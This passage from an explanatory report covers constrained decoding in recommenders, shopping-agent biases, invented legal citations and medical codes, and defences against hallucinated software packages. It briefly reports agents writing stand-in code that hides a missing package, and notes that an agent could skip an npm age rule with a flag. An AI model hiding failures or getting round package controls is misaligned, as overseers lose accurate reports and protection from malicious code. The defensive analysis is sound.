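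A trie goes out of date. The model can't recommend new items until the next rebuild, and it can still recommend sold-out products unless another rule removes them. *Omni-SID* (2026) describes either keeping separate tries for different periods or checking each finished ID. Checking is simpler but can leave too few recommendations.

### Rules that change while the model writes

One fixed trie is sometimes not enough. Uber Eats' model, for example, writes a page of 20 stores with five menu items under each. Every store must deliver to the user's location, and every item must be on its store's menu. The page can't repeat a store or include two from the same chain, so the set of valid stores shrinks as the model writes.

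Fang and colleagues number the stores in trie order, so stores whose code sequences begin the same way have consecutive numbers. For each possible next code, the software counts the stores in the corresponding range that deliver to the user and subtracts those ruled out for the page. It allows the code only if at least one store remains.

Suppose stores 1, 2 and 4 deliver to the user, and the page already lists 1 and 2. The software blocks a code that leads to stores 0 to 2, because store 0 doesn't deliver to the user and the other two are already on the page. It allows a code that leads to stores 3 and 4, because store 4 delivers to the user and isn't on the page yet.

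Each rule was removed in turn. Without the delivery areas and menus, 99.7% of the stores were real but outside the user's area. Without the record of earlier entries, 82.5% were repeats.

These rules add more time than YouTube's fixed list does. With a direct version, generating each token took about five times as long as it did with no constraint. The fastest version reduced this to about 1.7 times by working out the allowed codes on the CPU while the GPU ran the model.

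The trie, delivery areas and menus also have to come from the same version of the catalogue. Uber's software won't run if their entry counts differ, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that equal counts don't prove that the versions match.

Even a valid ID may match more than one item. At Uber, about ten menu items share each ID, so the software still has to pick one that the store sells. Fang and colleagues checked the finished pages but not this step.

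### Relevance, variety and repeats

Almost all the IDs in TIGER's top ten were valid, but only 4% to 7% of users reviewed one of those products next. These percentages understate the system's usefulness, since people may also like products they never reviewed.

Rare items are harder to recommend than popular ones. In *Beyond Semantic IDs*, Sun, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a TIGER-style model with a trie on about 3,400 films. The right film appeared in the top 100 recommendations 69% of the time on average when it was among the most popular quarter of films, and 26% when it was among the rarest quarter. A shortage of data about rare films is a likelier explanation for this gap than beam search, which loses every item whose code starts with a sequence it has dropped. A model that searched all the films by vector, without codes or a trie, had almost the same gap (70% and 26%).

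A trie can also increase repetition. In Goksu and colleagues' film test, adding a trie to the model raised the share of repeated titles from 3.1% to 4.9%, while the share of users whose next film was on the list stayed at about 7.4%. The model may have repeated some listed titles where it would otherwise have invented one. Software can prevent repeats by blocking earlier entries, as Uber's does.

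The spelling of the titles mattered more than the trie for accuracy. Moving "The" to the front of titles such as "Matrix, The" made 18% of the catalogue begin with the same token. With the original spelling, the list included the next film for 12.5% of users, compared with 10.7% after the change, and the model recommended 48% of the catalogue, compared with 41%. The original spelling may have helped the search because fewer titles began the same way, but the spelling also changed the training text, and each result comes from a single training run.

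### Shopping agents and longer lists of results

A shopping agent usually picks from a shop's search results, so its main risk is choosing a real product that doesn't suit the user. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this in a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents and paid for an order. An order had value only if it included every requested dish and the restaurant had every requested feature, such as outdoor seating. The researchers measured consumer welfare, the order's value minus the price paid.

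Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better choices as a result.

A 44% fall in welfare can come from a smaller fall in the share of right orders. Suppose a suitable meal is worth $20 and costs $9. A right order gains the customer $11, and a wrong one loses them $9. If the share of right orders falls from 90% to 70%, average welfare drops from $9 to $5, a fall of 44%.

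The researchers suggest that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable restaurants and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

### The order of results and offers

In the same simulated market, the order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third restaurant 57% of the time.

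The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Every model chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing. In a real market, though, this bias would reward sellers for answering quickly rather than for offering better food or lower prices.

Other experiments did find an effect of position on the page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models and a group of people on shopping choices. Order changed people's choices by about 4 percentage points. It affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano so strongly that better ratings could not overcome it, while o4-mini chose mostly by rating.

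In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose between two products and picked the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The figure rose to about 65% when the products differed only in a sales cue with little influence. Position therefore matters most when the options are nearly equal, and choosing the worse one then usually does the user little harm. But a shop that controls the order can steer many of those sales to the sellers it prefers.

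## How reliable are models with legal citations and medical codes?

Models that can search an official list of medical codes almost never give a code that doesn't exist, but they still often choose a real code that doesn't fit the patient. Legal research tools have a similar weakness. In a 2024 test of three leading products, 17% to 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, and these answers often named real cases.

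### Official numbers that change

A citation to an American court decision usually gives a volume, a series and a page. For example, 559 U.S. 280 is the decision that starts on page 280 of volume 559 of the *U.S. Reports*, which covers only the Supreme Court. Decisions of the federal appeals courts and of the district courts, where trials take place, appear in other series, so the citation also shows the level of the court. A statute citation such as 28 U.S.C. § 2254 refers to section 2254 of title 28 of the United States Code, in which each title covers a broad subject.

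Codes in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, are hierarchical. The letter gives a broad group, the first three characters give a category (such as M54 for back pain), and any further characters make the diagnosis more specific.

Courts overrule decisions, legislatures amend statutes, and diagnosis codes change every year, so models may have learned citations and codes that are no longer valid.

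A wrong number also often belongs to a real entry. Neighbouring sections and codes tend to cover related subjects, so a one-digit mistake can look reasonable. For example, section 2254 is about state prisoners who challenge their detention in federal court, and section 2255 is about federal prisoners.

### Court decisions about invented material

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of such decisions since 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve citations to nonexistent cases, while others involve false quotations, misdescribed sources or overturned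 decisions.

The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds more cases to the database, because the most recent quarters have had the least time to fill up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 on December 29, 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin apparently found about 230 of those after 2025 ended. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would exceed the first quarter's current count.

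### Why the count is not an error rate

A case enters the database only if someone files the material, the court notices and writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The database therefore omits fabrications that lawyers caught before filing. It also doesn't count the AI-assisted filings that had no such problem, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Use of AI is growing. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involve AI and fewer contain invented cases, then a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contain them. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully now that courts punish these mistakes, so the models may have improved less than the filings have.

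The people in the database aren't typical of everyone who uses AI for legal work, either. Most represented themselves, although more than 800 cases involve lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those who filed invented material had most often used chatbots, so the database is of little use for judging specialist research tools. The database also covers the United States best, where court records are easier to obtain. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, including suspected as well as confirmed cases.

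Courts also find some kinds of error more easily than others. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a January 2026 version of Charlotin's database, 47 involved at least one nonexistent case, 17 a misrepresented source and two an overturned decision. An opponent can detect a nonexistent case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Misused real cases are therefore probably more common than these numbers suggest.

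### Famous courts and obscure ones

An early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), measured errors in four models that are now long out of date. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and asked the models, without a search, for facts such as a case's citation, its author or whether it affirmed the lower court's ruling. On the questions the researchers could check against records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88%. These rates cover every kind of wrong answer, not only invented citations.

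All four models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Some questions, such as which court decided a case, were harder for lower-court cases because there are 94 district courts and 13 appeals courts but only one Supreme Court. Still, error rates followed the same order on the other questions, which suggests that the models also knew less about the lower courts.

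Dahl and colleagues measured a Supreme Court case's prominence by its place in the network of later citations. The models made fewer errors on prominent cases, and for three of the four models the error rate dropped sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The models also did better on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s than on the oldest and newest ones. Models similarly did better with common cloud functions than with rare ones. But prominence doesn't explain everything, since the models did worst on the District of Columbia's federal appeals court, one of the most influential.

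When the models lacked an answer, they often gave a familiar one. Llama 2, for example, credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a well-known nineteenth-century justice. The models also tended to answer yes when asked whether a case was real, even if it was made up. So, as with agent skills, asking the model whether a name exists was a poor check.

### Legal research tools that search first

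*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that search legal sources before answering. Their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or providing hallucination-free citations. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to each tool and graded the answers by hand. They had registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't select the ones that made the tools look bad. Some questions came from bar exams, others concerned recent changes in the law, differences between courts or basic facts about a case, and a few contained a false premise.

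An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. "Incomplete" answers were either refusals or correct answers without a citation. The last column excludes incomplete answers and can be calculated from the other columns.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, incomplete answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
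| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI has one of the lowest overall hallucination rates mainly because it gave few complete answers. It searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, not cases and statutes. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered directly, they weren't significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

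Answer length explains part of Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error made the whole answer count as a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same number of errors per word, its rate in the last column would have risen from 21% to about 31%. That increase is a little less than half of the gap between the two tools.

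These figures describe products from early 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and Magesh and colleagues didn't evaluate it. People still cite the range of 17% to 33%, for example in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), but it doesn't measure the error rate of current tools.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

In all ten of the Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, the cases, rules and statutes that the tool named exist. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different problems, so they don't show what share of errors involved real sources. But they do show how much an existence check would miss:

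- Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States*, a case about how much a convicted fraudster owes a bank.
- It attributed a company's announcement to the court that was hearing the case against the company.
- It reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.
- Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the very decision that had overruled it.

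Similarly, when asked about the "notable opinions" of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI answered with a real case that a different judge had decided. It should have said that no such judge existed. The search probably returned that case because its text often mentions the word "judge" and a plaintiff named William Luther.

LexisNexis promised that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case is irrelevant.

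Finding the right source is also harder in law than in a package registry. A question may have no single right document, and the answer may depend on combining several decisions. A passage with nearly the same wording may also come from the wrong state or from a decision that no longer applies.

More recent models still have some of these problems. Hicks describes a 2026 test in which the legal AI company Harvey evaluated AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. They also conceded points their clients didn't need to give up. Hicks gives no rates, so the test can't be compared with the 2024 results.

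### Statutes

A search for statutes has to account for date and jurisdiction as well as wording. A statute's text can change while its section number stays the same, so a question about an event in 2022 may depend on the version in force then rather than the current one. States can also have different rules on the same subject.

Magesh and colleagues found several errors of this kind. GPT-4 invented a statutory provision. Westlaw's tool cited a real bankruptcy rule, number 4007, but described a paragraph that the rule doesn't contain, so checking only that the rule exists would not have caught the error. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

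The tools sometimes handled changes in the law well. When one question assumed an outdated rule on the time limit for certain whistleblower lawsuits, Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the section as Congress had amended it. The study grouped its results by type of question, not type of source, so it has no separate error rate for statutes.

### Court rules on checking citations

By May 2024, more than 25 American federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Some newer rules focus on whether citations are accurate. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

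A lawyer can check the first requirement quickly. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, offers a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. If "accurately cited" means that the source must support the argument, the second requirement takes longer to check because someone has to read the source.

Lawyers can also get into trouble by trusting a respected source. In January 2026, a federal court in California dealt with a lawyer who had cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case after relying on the legal research service Bloomberg Law. According to Charlotin's summary, the court found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose a penalty.

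### Two kinds of wrong medical code

A medical code can be wrong because it doesn't exist or because the patient's record doesn't support it. If a doctor writes "no sign of pneumonia", for example, the code for pneumonia is real but wrong for that patient. It would also usually be wrong if the record mentioned only a case from years earlier.

*Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes a system that checks separately for medical codes that don't exist and codes that the patient's record doesn't support. A language model proposes codes, and a program rejects any that aren't in its list, which rules out nonexistent ones. Further checks look for supporting words in the record, negations such as "no sign of", dates, and codes that can't appear together. These checks reduce the number of unsupported codes but can't eliminate them.

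On 5,000 test cases, the system gave no nonexistent codes, while GPT-4 gave them 9% of the time at its most predictable setting. About 12% of the system's codes were still wrong, based on the 88% precision in the main results (the paper's summary lists 92%). The list had only 1,500 codes, about 2% of the full American set, so it left out many similar codes that the model could confuse. Yu works for a company that sells health software.

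### Thirty-three models with search results

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models choose between real codes from ICPC-2, a classification of about 1,300 codes for family doctors. The test used 437 phrases that people had typed into a Brazilian search engine for these codes, such as "dor coluna" (back pain). For each phrase, an embedding search returned between 10 and 200 candidates, and the model had to pick one code or give an empty answer.

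Most of the 33 models almost never gave a nonexistent code. This is largely due to the search results, but also to ICPC-2 itself. It uses about half of the 2,600 possible combinations of a letter and two digits, so even a random guess in that format would often be a real code.

The researchers scored the models with a version of the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct codes, and FP is the number of wrong ones. FN is the number of times a model gave no code even though the search had found a correct one. A perfect score is 1.

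At their best list length, 28 models had F1 scores above 0.8, but always taking the first search result scored 0.8044 without any language model. For a method that always answers, a score of 0.8044 means that 294 of the 437 codes were right, or 67%. The score is higher than the share of right codes because this version of F1 penalises a wrong choice only once, while many versions penalise it twice, as a wrong code and as a missed right one.

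The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.8737 with 100 candidates. Its published precision and recall make it possible to work out the underlying numbers.

| Outcome | First search result | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right code | 294 | 325 |
| Wrong code | 143 | 74 |
| No code, although a right one was listed | 0 | 20 |
| No code, and no right one listed | 0 | 18 |

GPT-4.5 therefore gave about half as many wrong codes as the simple method, partly because it sometimes declined to answer. The improvement in F1 score was smaller. For 64 of its 74 wrong codes, a right code was on the list, so a better search could have prevented only a few of them.

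de Almeida and colleagues found that models often chose a code even when none of the candidates fitted. By the same calculation, GPT-4.5 did so for 10 of 28 such phrases, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B for 19 of 27. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the key accepted only one of two codes that both seem reasonable. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

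### Calling the model only when it helps

In November 2026, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, described a system that uses a language model for only 32% of cases. It assigns short Russian diagnoses to three-character ICD-10 categories in four steps:

1. Small classifiers, trained on 8,552 diagnoses with known codes, produce a list of ten candidates.
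2. A second program reorders the candidates without a language model.
3. Another program predicts whether a language model is likely to improve the choice. If so, the model Qwen3.5-122B picks from the ten.
4. A final program decides which of the resulting choices to use.

The researchers tested it on 1,511 other diagnoses.

| Method | Right category | Cases that used a language model |
|---|---|---|
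| First candidate from the classifiers | 74.3% | 0% |
| Candidates reordered by the second program | 78.6% | 0% |
| Qwen picks from the ten candidates every time | 80.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, without a list | 81.0% | 100% |
| Full system | 83.2% | 32% |

Even without the second program, calling Qwen only when it seemed useful gave better results (82.1%) than calling it every time (80.4%). In the cases the system skipped, Qwen would have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

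The full system beat GPT-5.6-Sol by about 33 diagnoses out of 1,511, which could partly be chance. It also had the advantage of learning from thousands of diagnoses in the same collection, where it could pick up any local coding habits. GPT-5.6-Sol had no examples or list of candidates. Its result suggests that a strong recent model can recall common three-character categories fairly well.

The right category was among the ten candidates 93% of the time, and the full system chose it in about 89% of those cases. The system was less accurate on rare groups of diseases than on common ones, and it often assigned diagnoses from rare groups to a common group. The 83.2% accuracy applies only to the first three characters of a code, which give a broad category. M54, for example, covers many kinds of back pain, and most American diagnosis codes are longer.

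### What each list can guarantee

Medical codes have a complete official list for each year, so software can reject any code that isn't on it, or use constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing one. Case law has no comparable list. Courts issue new decisions every day, and even a collection with 18 million citations is incomplete. A citation missing from the collection may be invented, or it may refer to a real decision.

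A list of legal citations or medical codes can't show whether an entry fits. The evidence for a diagnosis is at least in the patient's record, which the software can search for negations and dates, while the evidence for a legal citation is in the cited decision and in how later courts treated it.

Commercial databases called citators track those later decisions and flag cases that are no longer good law. But filtering out flagged citations can hide a problem. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect that the software removed the flagged citations after the model wrote the answer, which left the outdated claim in place and made it harder to check.

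## What do existence checks and allow-lists add?

An existence check stops almost every invented package name, because people register only about 1% of those names within six months. It can't stop the few that an attacker has registered, or real packages that are wrong for the task. An allow-list can block many of these, but it also blocks good packages that nobody has approved.

### Registered or approved

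An existence check shows whether anyone has registered a name. This is strong evidence for diagnosis codes, because a government body issues every code, but weak evidence on PyPI and npm, where anyone with an email address can register a package. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or about 350 a day.

An allow-list shows that someone responsible has approved a name. The list's value depends on how they decided. One company may approve a package after reading its code, and another because many people already use it.

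### How many invented names people register

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket the list of names that all five of his models had invented. The next day he accidentally put the list in a public repository, where it stayed until November 7. This allowed him to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

Before checking the registries, he committed to comparing these names with unpublished ones that exactly four models had invented, grouped by frequency and length. None of the 87 published names in this comparison were registered, while 2 of the 101 unpublished ones were. Across the whole survey, 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered, at nearly the same rate for published names (1 of 104) as for unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

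The experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had raised the rate to 3%, the chance of finding no registrations among 87 names would still have been 7%. Churilov's 95% interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but that limit depends partly on the two registrations in the comparison group and would have been about 4 points without them. Few people may have seen the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of an archived copy and one public copy of the repository.

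One of the 25 registered packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, including one whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the packages were malicious.

An existence check in November would still have caught 99% of the distinct invented names. But the check has to run when the agent installs the package, because a name that is free in May could belong to an attacker by August. Half of the registrations of unpublished names came at least 89 days after April 30.

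The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware. For 13 of them, npm had replaced the malware with a placeholder, so a simple lookup reports that the package exists. The other ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages.

Registered names can also mislead a model during training. Churilov describes a method that uses registry lookups to teach models which names are invented. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup labels it as valid.

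### Reserved names

Registries can prevent some of these attacks by refusing to let outsiders claim a name. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and rejects some names that are too similar to existing ones. On npm, only the owner of a prefix such as `@ember/` can publish under it.

These rules already protect many of the names that models invent. In April, Churilov sent out a list of 139 names, some of which he later found to be valid. According to PyPI's security team and Socket, an outsider could have registered 53 of them, 41 on PyPI and 12 on npm. A registry could also reserve the names that several models invent, although new models may invent different ones.

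### Judging packages that exist

*Names Can Hurt* tested a detector with two checks. The first looks up each name on PyPI and rejects those that don't exist, apart from a few known import names. The second uses a small classifier to judge the registered packages by ten features, including the number of maintainers, whether there is a GitHub link, and how closely the name resembles one of 15,000 popular packages. If the detector flags a name, the model tries again with more randomness. If that fails, a larger model takes over.

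The researchers gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the larger model. They designed 105 of the requests to provoke mistakes.

| Stage | Requests with no flagged package so far |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 186 (62%) |
| After a second attempt | 214 (71%) |
| After the larger model | 228 (76%) |

A request counted as clean if the detector flagged nothing, so any bad package it missed counted as a success. The larger model produced a clean result for only 14 of the 85 requests it received. It often invented the same names as the smaller model, and the researchers suggest using a model from another family instead.

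Many of the detector's warnings may have been false alarms about correct import statements. Of its 90 flags on registered names, 54 were for import names of well-known packages: 36 for `pil`, and the rest for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. The published counts don't separate imports from install commands, so some of the 54 may be real mistakes.

These false alarms result from a security rule. The detector has a table that converts import names into package names, but uses it only when PyPI has no package with the import name. Without this rule, an attacker could register an import name such as `cv2`, and the detector would accept it as the real package `opencv-python`. Someone has registered `pil`, so the detector doesn't use the table for it.

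The detector also tends to flag new packages for months, because they have few of the signs it looks for. An attacker could fake some of those signs, for example by adding a GitHub link, but the researchers didn't test this. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link provided 82% of the classifier's signal. A one-line rule that flags a package only if it has no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did just as well. Both had F1 scores close to 1, but each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 bad packages.

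### Enforcing a list outside the model

To enforce an allow-list, a company needs software that the agent can't change:

- **Packages:** A private mirror is a company's own package server. The company sets pip or npm to install from the mirror, which refuses anything outside its rules.
- **Tools and skills:** The program that runs the agent can show it only approved tools and refuse calls to any others. It can also load skills only from a collection that the company has reviewed.
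- **Websites:** A network filter can limit the agent to permitted domains. This control is coarse, because permitting GitHub's domain gives access to every public project there.

The network filter also stops an agent from bypassing the mirror and using the public registry. Packages can also come from other sources, such as code repositories and ordinary web addresses. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes settings that block these sources. In May 2026, npm still allowed them all by default but planned to block installs from code repositories in version 12. By default, pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, blocks such sources only for packages that other packages require, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*.

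A setting on the agent's computer is a weak control if the agent can run commands. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a help page for a private mirror, shows how to make npm refuse any version less than seven days old. It also shows how to skip that rule for a single install by adding `--min-release-age=0`. An agent could add that flag too, but a rule on the mirror would still apply.

### Minimum package age

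A minimum-age rule automatically refuses very new releases to give other people time to find malware first. The table's versions and units for the three main JavaScript package managers come from mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

| Program | Setting | Unit | First version |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | days | 11.10.0 (February 2026) |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | minutes | 10.16 (September 2025) |
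| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | minutes | 4.10.0 |

npm leaves the rule off by default, while pnpm has applied a one-day minimum since version 11. npm converts the age into a cut-off date, as owlstronaut, in *fix min release age zero*, explains, and considers only versions published before it. An established package therefore usually installs in an older version, while a brand-new package has no older version and fails.

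The delay works best when attackers take over a popular package, because many people install the bad version within hours and someone is likely to notice. It probably helps less against slopsquatting. After Eriksen registered the invented name `react-codeshift`, the package had only one to four downloads a day, so malware in it could have gone unnoticed for much longer. An attacker can also register a name and wait out the delay, an objection that Socket reports critics of the rule make about attackers in general.

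A delay can also hold back an urgent security fix, so pnpm lets developers exempt packages they trust. According to JFrog, the error message npm shows when it refuses a package may not mention the age rule, so an agent might conclude that the package is broken and choose a worse one.

The rules on the mirror and on the agent's computer also have to be compatible. A user on the Inedo Community Forums reported that their mirror, which required packages to be at least seven days old, blocked the latest version of a package even though it was about seven and a half days old. The installation worked after the user set npm's own minimum to eight days, presumably because npm then requested an older version.

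### How much a short list covers

Reviewing all of PyPI would be impractical, but a small part of it accounts for most use. *Critical Open Source Packages*, a list from the project ecosyste.ms, contains the packages that make up 80% of downloads or 80% of dependent projects. It includes 523 of PyPI's roughly 860,000 packages, according to *showing our work* (2026), a blog post by the person who runs ecosyste.ms.

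Use is less concentrated in some other collections. The table also draws on the *PyPI Download Statistics Dataset*; on *require* (2023), which covers add-ons for the statistics program Stata; and on Chainguard's *The State of Trusted Open Source* (2025), which covers container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). The figures for agent skills come from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of the skill registry ClawHub.

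| Short list | Share of the collection | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most downloaded PyPI packages | 0.003% | 18% of downloads |
| 523 critical PyPI packages | 0.06% | 80% of downloads or dependent projects |
| 100 most popular Stata add-ons | 3% | 71% of downloads |
| Chainguard's most popular images | 1.37% | about half of downloads |
| Most downloaded tenth of ClawHub skills | 10% | 47% of downloads |

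npm may need a longer list than PyPI. In *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019), the 20 most popular packages accounted for 33% of downloads on PyPI but only about 6% on npm.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of what people need. *showing our work* argues that they mostly count automated systems reinstalling the same packages. For Stata, download counts understate how concentrated use is, since the top 100 add-ons account for 71% of downloads but 98% of uses in the code behind papers in leading economics journals.

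A list that covers most downloads can still omit much of what a particular company uses. Chainguard's less popular images account for about half of downloads but make up 61% of the average customer's collection. Chainguard sells maintained images, so it has an interest in showing that the rarer ones matter. A company can estimate how much of its own use a list covers better from its installation records than from public download counts.

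### What a 95% list would do

Suppose an agent requests 1,000 packages, of which 900 are right, 60 are real but wrong, and 40 have invented names that nobody has registered. The company's allow-list contains 95% of the right packages and half of the real but wrong ones.

| Outcome | Existence check | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Right package installed | 900 | 855 |
| Right package refused | 0 | 45 |
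| Wrong package installed | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong package refused | 0 | 30 |
| Invented name refused | 40 | 40 |

The allow-list halves the number of wrong packages installed, but 45 of its 115 refusals are mistakes. If a person reviews every refusal, running an existence check first removes the 40 invented names and leaves 75 requests to review. The reviewer also has to consider the task, because `camelot` may be safe but is the wrong package for a developer who needs `camelot-py`.

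An allow-list is more likely to block a job that needs several packages. If each of ten required packages independently has a 95% chance of being on the list, all ten will be on it about 60% of the time. The actual figure should be higher, because packages that people use together are often on the list together.

Allow-lists may rarely block packages in everyday coding, since agents added a new package in only 1.3% of the pull requests in the library study mentioned earlier. Even if a list blocked half of those packages, it would affect fewer than one pull request in 150. But newly added packages are more likely than those already in use to be missing from the list, so coverage estimates based on past use are too high for them.

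### Problems within an approved list

A popular package may no longer be maintained. *weekend at bernies* (2026) examined 5,874 code repositories behind the critical packages of 16 package managers. About 12% were dead, meaning the owner had archived the project or nobody with the power to make changes had responded to problems in the past year. For PyPI, the figure was 8%. The critical packages also had 110 published security warnings for which no fixed version existed.

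An approved name can also have unsafe versions. `cryptography` is among PyPI's 20 most downloaded packages, but version 41.0.3 has known flaws. An allow-list therefore needs to specify versions, and someone has to update it when new flaws are discovered.

Automated scanners can't yet replace human approval of agent skills. Xiong and Zhang found 65,175 skills on the ClawHub registry in June 2026, almost twice as many as 91 days earlier. About 78% had no stars or comments, so there was little sign that other users had examined them. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked.

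To see which scanner was right, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills the reviewers considered worrying, meaning that they deserved a closer look, not that they were malicious. The worst flagged 22%. These percentages are weighted to represent a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Even so, a company that approved every skill its scanner passed would probably approve many that a careful reviewer would question.

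### Evidence from agents

The argument for allow-lists is based on their design, not on trials with agents. Neither Churilov nor *Names Can Hurt* tested an allow-list. An enforced list keeps out unapproved packages, but its effect on an agent's work depends on what the agent does after a refusal. The agent might find an approved alternative, write the code itself or give up. It might also hide the problem by writing a stand-in for the package, as some agents in Matter's study did.

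## What happens when defences are tested on the same task?

In tests on package recommendation, the only defence that removes all invented names is restricting the model to registered names as it writes. Retrieval usually reduces the number of invented names but can increase it, and changing the model itself removes most of them. None of these tests shows how often the remaining names are the right packages.

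### Seven defences on eight small models

Djire and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four languages and had GPT-4o-mini turn each package's description into a coding task. They then asked eight open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to list useful packages for each task. They compared the models' ordinary settings with seven defences:

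- Retrieval adds five packages from the registry to the prompt.
- Self-refinement has the model criticise and rewrite its answer up to five times.
- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Nudging takes a token from a second model whenever the first is unsure.
- Contrastive decoding favours tokens that the model rates much more highly than a weaker model does.
- DoLa makes a similar comparison within one model, between its final layer of processing and earlier layers.
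- Active layer-contrastive decoding (ALCD) uses DoLa's method only where the model is uncertain.

The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented, averaged over the eight models.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 23% | 35% | 38% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | 11% | 36% | 12% | 13% | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 19% | 18% | 30% | 35% | 25.6% |
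| Self-refinement | 19% | 18% | 32% | 33% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | 19% | 19% | 33% | 36% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 24% | 25% | 33% | 37% | 29.8% |
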